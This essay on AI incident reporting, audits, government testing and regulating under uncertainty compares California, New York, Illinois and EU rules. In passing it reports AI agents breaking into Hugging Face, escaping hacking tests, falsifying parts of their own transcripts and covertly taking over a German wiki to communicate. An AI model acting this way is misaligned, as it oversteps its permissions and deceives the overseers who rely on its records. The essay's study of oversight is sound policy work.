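The response worked well in some ways. OpenAI told the public two days after its alert, much sooner than California's 15-day limit would have required. Anthropic then searched its own records and urged other developers to do the same. It also publicly corrected its first account, although the correction made its models look worse. A company facing a fine for each incident might have searched less thoroughly and published only the minimum.

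But OpenAI was under some pressure, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might eventually have traced it. Anthropic's January incident is a better test of what happens when no victim raises the alarm publicly, and Anthropic knew nothing about it for seven months.

The operators also decided most of what outsiders could learn. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it needs good relationships with companies and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

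Voluntary disclosure was therefore fast and gave the public much of the detail it now has, but it is a poor basis for judging how common such incidents are. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log these cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Without such logs, an outsider can't tell whether a developer that reports nothing has had no incidents or hasn't looked for any.

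AISI can't settle the question by ordering developers to search their records. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power even to make developers share their models, and depends on their goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during development. It added that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

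## Disclosure, incident reports and outside testing

Some governments now have legal powers that AISI lacks. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since then, three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the EU has gained the power to fine them, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed two of them. Most of these measures make companies share what they already know, while audits and government tests can also reveal what the companies missed.

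### Safety frameworks and incident reports in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, and protects unreleased models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators contributed.

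The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in a listed way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The law would not cover a bank's AI agent that wrongly refuses thousands of refunds.

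California's officials learn somewhat more than the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models its own staff use. This duty covers internal deployment, which most product safety law does not, but the office receives only the summary.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but will get an annual summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1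 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopts California's thresholds and much of its wording. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so they have less room to investigate for weeks before the deadline starts to run. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules requiring more information after an incident, without a new law.

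Fines under New York's amended RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law requires a developer to warn competitors or testing bodies about an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack showed the need for better rules on sharing information. AISI's own test went wrong four days after OpenAI's announcement, so an anonymised total published the following January would not have helped it.

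### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

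A developer that signs the code sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice* explains. The code allows ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories keep records of their safety work for at least ten years but publish only summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

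The code is less clear about which incidents count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves open. Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, but Meta refused, complaining of "legal uncertainties" (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to prove that it does.

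Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's highest fine. The table also includes Illinois, which passed its own law in July 2026.

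| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company filings in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
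| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |

### Independent audits

Under the California and New York laws, a company mostly describes its own conduct. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires every large frontier developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies with the law's rules on frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up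 about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers can't easily avoid the audit by staying away.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the methods used. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

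Even when state officials ask for the report, the company can remove trade secrets and security details. An official who suspects that the redactions hide an important finding would need some other legal power to read it.

The auditor also has no outside standard for how safe a model should be. The audit confirms that companies comply "with their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. If a company's framework never requires hacking tests to be isolated from the internet, an auditor has no violation to report when agents get out. A strict company could even do worse in an audit than a careless one, because it made more commitments that it could break.

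The reliability of outside testing can also depend on who pays for it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants there for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other technicians to recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

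Illinois has adopted only part of this remedy. A developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a more agreeable one next year. The state could assign auditors itself, though this might not help much if only two or three firms can do the work. Rechecking a sample of each auditor's findings would probably be more useful, and the state would need to see the unredacted evidence to do it.

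California is first deciding who is competent to audit. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must employ qualified staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. They may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

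The final version of SB 813 is much weaker than earlier ones. The January version would have created a state commission on AI safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The law as signed doesn't require anyone to use a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That seems a sensible compromise, because a legal shield would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

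The designated organisations report to California every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings about particular models, so the state may learn little about the systems they audit. A developer might still hire one of these organisations for its compulsory audit in Illinois, which would give the California scheme more effect than its voluntary terms suggest.

### Employees and subpoenas

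An employee can tell a government about something the company left out of its reports. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

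These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something strange has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois uses the same definition. New York dropped the special protection from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

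Whistleblower rules probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The OpenAI employees who saw the warning signs in May were apparently not hiding a scandal, but the information did not reach the right managers. SB 53 requires companies to share internal disclosures with directors and officers once a quarter, which could easily have been too late.

The FTC can demand documents without relying on companies to disclose them voluntarily. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency used its existing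 power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't need a new AI law.

A subpoena can reach emails and meeting notes that no published framework would include, and a court can enforce it. But the FTC usually keeps the material confidential while it investigates, and it examines whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, not whether a model is safe. The state laws may make the FTC's work easier, because its lawyers can compare the specific promises in a published framework with the company's internal records.

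### Testing by governments

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, both test advanced models, sometimes before release. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. CAISI has a $10 million budget. Both depend on agreements with developers, who can refuse a test or limit what the testers see.

When either body finds a problem, it tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. This can work well. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the fix took little effort and was in OpenAI's interest. Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a delay, so nobody knows what would happen if a test gave a company reason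 to postpone its most important release of the year.

The European Commission can go further. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But at present, the government body with the most power over developers has fewer specialists than the one with the most testing experience, which has no power over them.

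Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, thinks testing should come first, and that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before they turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). This is a reasonable argument against setting detailed technical requirements now, since they could soon be out of date.

The argument for testing models before regulating them is weaker against rules on access. Testers can't understand a model that its developer won't show them, and a law requiring developers to show it is itself a regulation. Bailey's own institution has legal powers to demand information from the banks it supervises, and it doesn't wait until it fully understands a bank to use those powers. It is also unclear when the testing stage would end, since developers replace their models every few months.

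### Making AI agents visible

Tests of a model don't show where people are using it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined several ways of finding out, including identifiers for agents and logs of their activity.

An identifier is a label that an agent presents when it deals with a website, a company or another agent. It could name the underlying model, the organisation running the agent and someone to contact if things go wrong. If refund agents had identifiers, a regulator could learn that forty banks were running the same model. Identifiers might also have allowed Hugging Face to trace its intruders itself, instead of learning from OpenAI who they were.

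However, an agent that is breaking into a system is unlikely to present its identifier, and a criminal can remove one. Identifiers would work better if websites refused or restricted agents without them, though this would only limit access that appears legitimate, not break-ins. The AI Act already requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but the notice doesn't have to include which model it is or how many copies are running.

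Activity logs record what an agent did, so investigators can reconstruct an incident. METR relied on such records at OpenAI, where some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. A separate system that the agents can't edit should therefore keep the log. Logs also contain private information, since those of an assistant that books appointments and answers email would cover most of what its user does. Chan and colleagues warn about privacy risks and the concentration of power. It would be safer for the companies running the agents to keep the logs, and release them after an incident or under a legal order, than for a government to collect them all.

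A simpler idea is a register where banks, hospitals and public offices would list the agents they use for important decisions, with each agent's model and purpose. The register would show where AI is in use and would require some paperwork, but it would go out of date whenever a developer replaced a model. Companies would have to update it automatically for it to be very useful.

### What the number of reports can show

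Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year. If companies detect half of them and report 60% of those, the regulator receives 300 reports and sees 30% of the incidents. In general:

*R* = *N* × *d* × *r*

Here *R* is the number of reports, *N* the number of incidents, *d* the share that companies detect and *r* the share of detected incidents that they report.

Suppose the regulator receives 450 reports the next year. If *d* and *r* stayed the same, incidents rose to 1,500. But if companies detected 75% of incidents and reported 80% of those, there were only 750 incidents, a quarter fewer than the year before, even though reports rose by half. A newspaper would probably report a 50% increase in AI incidents in either case.

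Reporting laws mainly affect *r*. A company that never searches its logs has few discoveries to report, and California's deadline starts only when the company discovers something. Detection can be poor even at a company that searches carefully. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents it now knows about, so that search detected at most 75% of all the incidents, including any still unknown.

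Punishment can lower *r*, since an employee may hesitate to record something that will lead to a fine. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

A regulator with a second source of reports can estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose victims independently report 200 incidents, and 60 of these also appear among the companies' 300 reports. The companies therefore reported 30% of the victims' incidents. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is again 1,000. This estimate will be too low if serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are. California and Illinois both let members of the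 public report incidents, so officials there could try this.

Narrow definitions make the problem worse. If only 2% of the 1,000 incidents meet the legal test, 20 qualify. At the same rates, the state then receives six reports, which may each be worth reading but are too few to show a trend.

### Early results

Most of the early public evidence on compliance comes from the EU. California's reporting duty has applied for eleven months, but its first annual summary isn't due until January, and outsiders don't know how many reports developers have filed.

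Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The code's separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches supports their view, although the Act defines a serious incident more narrowly. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that other lawyers doubt the Act covers such incidents at all.

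In a second case, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring. The agents communicated through the site, where they wrote about 18,000 posts. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed the finding. It has since filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

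In a third case, involving the software library service RubyGems, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, though the two were in contact. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, so OpenAI may or may not have broken the rule.

In addition to receiving reports, the AI Office formally requests information from companies. It sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed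 the summer's incidents. The office had decided that the companies' voluntary documents were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. This is a change from August, when outsiders had only what the companies chose to share. It does not yet show that the answers have led to safer systems, and the answers are not public.

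### Paperwork and the people who read it

Disclosure can turn into a routine in which lawyers produce long documents that commit the company to very little. SB 53 leaves room for this because it lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. Its supporters see disclosure as a first step. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law is meant to build the evidence for later regulation. Whether it does will depend on someone comparing the documents with what companies do.

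Since 2021, for example, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The omission came out because the crash happened on a public street and was caught on video, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. No bystanders would see an AI agent's misconduct inside a developer's own network, so a false report about it would be much harder to catch.

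The offices that receive the reports may also struggle to understand them. California sends them to an agency that mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York sends them to a financial regulator. Neither had a reason to employ many AI specialists before these laws. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law, which should help it hire specialists. It also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

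The states don't each need a full team of experts, however. California and Illinois can pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office can share them with other agencies. CAISI's staff could read reports from all three states and notice when the same fault appeared in more than one, but none of the three laws requires the states to share their reports.

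## Making rules before the evidence is in

Incident reports and audits take years to produce a useful record, and a government may have to decide on a rule long before then. A small calculation shows what the choice in this evidence dilemma depends on.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make banks recheck every refund that an AI agent refuses. Let *p* be the probability that the agents do serious harm, *H* the yearly loss if they do and nobody regulates them, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule, which banks pay even if the rule proves needless. After a year, the government will have evidence showing whether the agents do serious harm. Assume for now that the rule would prevent all of that harm.

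Acting now costs *C* in the first year, while waiting costs *pH* on average. From the second year the government knows the truth and has a rule only if it needs one, whatever it did before. It should therefore act now if

*p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm *H* is $1 billion and the cost of the rule *C* is $100 million, the threshold is 10%. A government that puts the probability at 20% would lose $200 million on average by waiting, twice the cost of the rule. If the rule prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 20%.

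Harm can outlast its cause. If the agents leak customers' identity documents, criminals can go on using them for years after the government steps in. A needless rule can also survive, because the firms that sell checking services will lobby to keep it. Suppose the first year's harm costs *H* a year for *n* years, and a needless rule takes *m* years to repeal. Waiting now costs *pnH* on average. Acting costs *C* in the first year and, with probability 1 − *p*, another *C* in each of the next *m* − 1 years. The two are equal when

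*p* = *mC* / (*nH* + (*m* − 1)*C*)

| Situation | Years of harm (*n*) | Years of needless rule (*m*) | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end after a year | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Harm is hard to reverse | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Rule is hard to repeal | 1 | 10 | 53% |
| Both are hard to undo | 10 | 10 | 9% |

Two people who agree about *p*, *H* and *C* can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Supporters of early AI rules tend to stress irreversible harm, while opponents stress rules that never get repealed. If both are right, the threshold barely changes. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct amounts to keeping *n* and *m* small.

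The government may also not know *p*. Suppose one expert says 2% and another says 30%. A government that trusts them equally can use the average, 16%, and act. Under deep uncertainty, it has no good reason to weight them equally, or in any other way. It could instead choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. If it acts and the 2% estimate is right, it spends $100 million to avoid an average loss of $20 million, a mistake of $80 million. If it waits and the 30% estimate is right, it loses an average of $300 million to save $100 million, a mistake of $200 million. So it should act. But if the higher estimate were 15%, the mistake of waiting would shrink to $50 million, and the government should wait. This method uses only the most extreme estimates, so one eccentric expert, or one paid by the industry, can change the answer.

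Better knowledge also has a dollar value in this model. When *p* is 10%, acting and waiting both cost $100 million on average. A government that knew the truth from the start would need the rule in only one case out of ten, at an average cost of $10 million. A government without that knowledge should therefore be willing to pay up to $90 million for it. The model's figures are invented, but a government that faces several decisions of this size has good reason to spend more on testing than the $10 million a year that the US federal centre gets.

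The calculation assumes that evidence will arrive after a year whatever the government does. Economists who have modelled the problem disagree about this assumption.

### Two economic models of learning about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that a society learns about a technology's dangers simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, since a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

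Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. If the initial probability is *μ*₀ and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of *λ* a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀)

In their example, *μ*₀ is 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%. The best plan is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage and extend it as the probability falls. They assume that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

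If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here, partly because the technology's potential damage also grows faster. Also, when benefits grow nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of that value. The result depends on potential damages being large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology earns it, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

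Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can slow them down, but a single rate for all sectors can't change which sectors go first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media platform even if it does terrible damage to a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the most dangerous sectors until a set date can do better than leaving companies alone, but the regulator has to know roughly which sectors those are. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true values of the few numbers that determine the 40 years.

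Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. Here, harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. There are two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability *μ*, a larger damage *d*. If society can abandon the technology after the first period, adopting it everywhere at once is worthwhile when

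*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

The first two terms are the average result in the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period if the technology proves harmless, reduced by a discount factor *δ*. If *b* is 1, *d* is 5 and *δ* is 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if *μ* is below 20%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 32%. At 30%, society loses 0.5 on average in the first period but gains 0.63 on average in the second, because it stops if it finds harm and continues if it doesn't.

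If adoption is irreversible, there is again reason for caution. An optimist should then adopt more slowly than if there were no chance to learn, while a pessimist may still want to adopt on a small scale to find out more. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning" because in their model people can discover the technology's dangers without using it.

Gans also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm with certainty, which overestimates regulators' ability to detect it. If full adoption reveals harm only half the time, then at a probability of 30% it loses about 0.41 on average instead of gaining 0.13, because society sometimes mistakes undetected harm for safety and continues using AI. The argument for adopting AI quickly to learn about it therefore depends on how well monitoring detects harm. A regulator who gets complaint figures from the banks' own agents might not learn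 of harm for a long time.

Neither assumption fits all of AI. A laboratory test can show whether a model is able to write code that breaks into a server, although the result is less certain if the model can detect that it is being tested. No laboratory test would have found the rise in German petrol margins. Reversibility also varies, since a bank can switch off a refund agent but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. The two models together favour trying the refund agent at a few banks, with close monitoring, and testing the downloadable model thoroughly before release.

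### How much evidence to demand

In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and a large group of AI and policy researchers argued in *Science* that AI policy should rest on evidence, and that governments should write policies that produce more of it. They proposed encouraging tests before release, making companies publish their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

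Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulators who want to learn more about AI's risks, and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more.

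These positions are closer than they sound, since both groups want companies to disclose more before anyone has proved serious harm. One group mainly fears rules with no basis in fact, while the other fears endless requests for one more study. The tobacco comparison is limited because the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing strong evidence. The evidence that AI might escape human control is much thinner, and someone who asks for more of it may be asking in good faith.

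Other past alarms turned out to be largely false. In the mid-1970s biologists worried that splicing genes between organisms might create dangerous new germs. They paused some experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines. The feared germs did not appear, and the institutes relaxed most of the restrictions within about six years. The early caution delayed some research, but the mistake did fairly little harm because officials could loosen the guidelines without a new law.

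Different rules should require different standards of evidence. A modest suspicion can justify a duty to report incidents, and the reports provide evidence sooner. An order to withdraw a product that millions of people use should require much stronger evidence.

Another objection is that talk of extreme risks distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that warnings of doomsday suit technology companies and hold back regulation of present harms such as biased decisions. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

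That is good evidence about public opinion, but legislators don't have time to address everything the public worries about. California's law on frontier developers covers only disasters, while the EU's AI Act covers both job-screening software and the most powerful models. Competition for legislators' attention seems to be a real problem, but one they can avoid.

The dispute is also about who supplies the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines what people cite in comments to US agencies on AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the options under discussion. It also describes the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by burying the agency in technical material. In the model above, a captured agency would probably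 overestimate *C* and underestimate *p*.

Liability lets a government act without settling *p*. A company that has to pay for the harm its AI causes has a reason to estimate the probability itself, using information the government lacks. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, written for the expert group that advised California, Weil, Arnold and Bullock call liability "well-suited to conditions of uncertainty". They warn against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for following a safety standard before anyone knows which safeguards work. But liability depends on victims discovering the harm and proving its cause, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

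### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive regulation tries to escape the dilemma by including a plan for revising the rule. An if-then rule goes furthest because it sets the response before the evidence arrives. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, promising stronger safeguards if its models developed certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

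But the company that makes such a promise can change it. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Anthropic has already overhauled the policy, and objects that the White House's plan for AI has no answer for "when the next safety commitment quietly disappears". A legislature can write the trigger into law, but the trigger then becomes outdated, as the training thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws already have. A trigger based on what a model can do would last longer, though someone would have to run the tests, and the developer would have a reason to want a low score.

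Scheduled reviews are supposed to identify outdated rules. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set its standard for lead in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, while research showed that much smaller amounts harm children's brains. Environmental groups sued, a federal court ordered a review in 2005, and three years later the agency made the standard ten times stricter. The deadline achieved little by itself, but it gave outsiders grounds to sue. A review clause in an AI law would probably need the same right to sue and a much shorter interval.

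A sunset clause is harsher, because the rule or power ends on a set date unless someone renews it. The legal basis for the US government's bulk collection of phone records expired in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The deadline forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the programme instead of renewing it. But an expiry date can also end a rule that nearly everyone supports. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly, so the programme lapsed and inspections stopped. AI rules with expiry dates would run the same risk in a Congress that struggles to schedule a vote on AI.

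It also matters who can renew a temporary measure. Under US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, yet neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019. Ellison (2021), in the *Duke Law Journal*, proposed that emergency economic powers lapse unless Congress votes to continue them.

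Delegated rulemaking lets an agency fill in or update the details without a new law, but a new government can remove them just as easily. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration used its export control powers to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the export of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, which wasted the work of companies that had spent four months preparing to comply. The reversal also hindered the government later. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the rule would have created a legal category for controlling model weights, and the government had no such category when it decided in June 2026 that two AI models were too dangerous to leave uncontrolled.

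### Sandboxes and resilience

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a few companies try a product on real customers under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This is close to the small-scale adoption that Gans, based on his model, recommends to a cautious regulator. Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" for a different policy, which lets whole sectors adopt the technology but makes the most dangerous ones wait.

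Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial companies in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This suggests that investors valued the regulator's attention, but it is not evidence that the regulator learned anything useful about harm. Companies may also advertise their place in a sandbox as a sign of official approval.

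The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A regulator could use one to watch a refund agent handle a few thousand disputes and have staff check a random sample of the refusals. The regulator would learn much less about how forty banks' agents behave together, because only a few companies take part and they know it is watching.

Resilience measures limit the damage whatever its cause, so a government can justify them without agreeing on *p*. In Gans's model they lower *d*, the damage, and he compares them to insurance. The more a government invests in limiting harm, the less it needs to learn before it allows a technology. His examples include general cybersecurity spending and a digital library with timestamps that nobody can alter, which would let people recognise forged historical records.

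In cryptography, governments prepared for a threat before it arrived. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to design post-quantum algorithms, although no existing quantum computer could break the algorithms then in use. It published the first finished standards in August 2024. When AI models found weaknesses in some current cryptography in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could respond by moving to the new standards sooner. The preparation for quantum computers therefore also helped against a threat that hardly anyone had predicted.

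The same case shows how resilience fails. A standard protects only those who adopt it, and many organisations had put off doing so because the danger seemed far away. Spending on resilience is easy to justify but also easy to postpone because it isn't tied to a particular threat with a date. Resilience also can't help with harm from which nobody recovers.

### The export controls of June 2026

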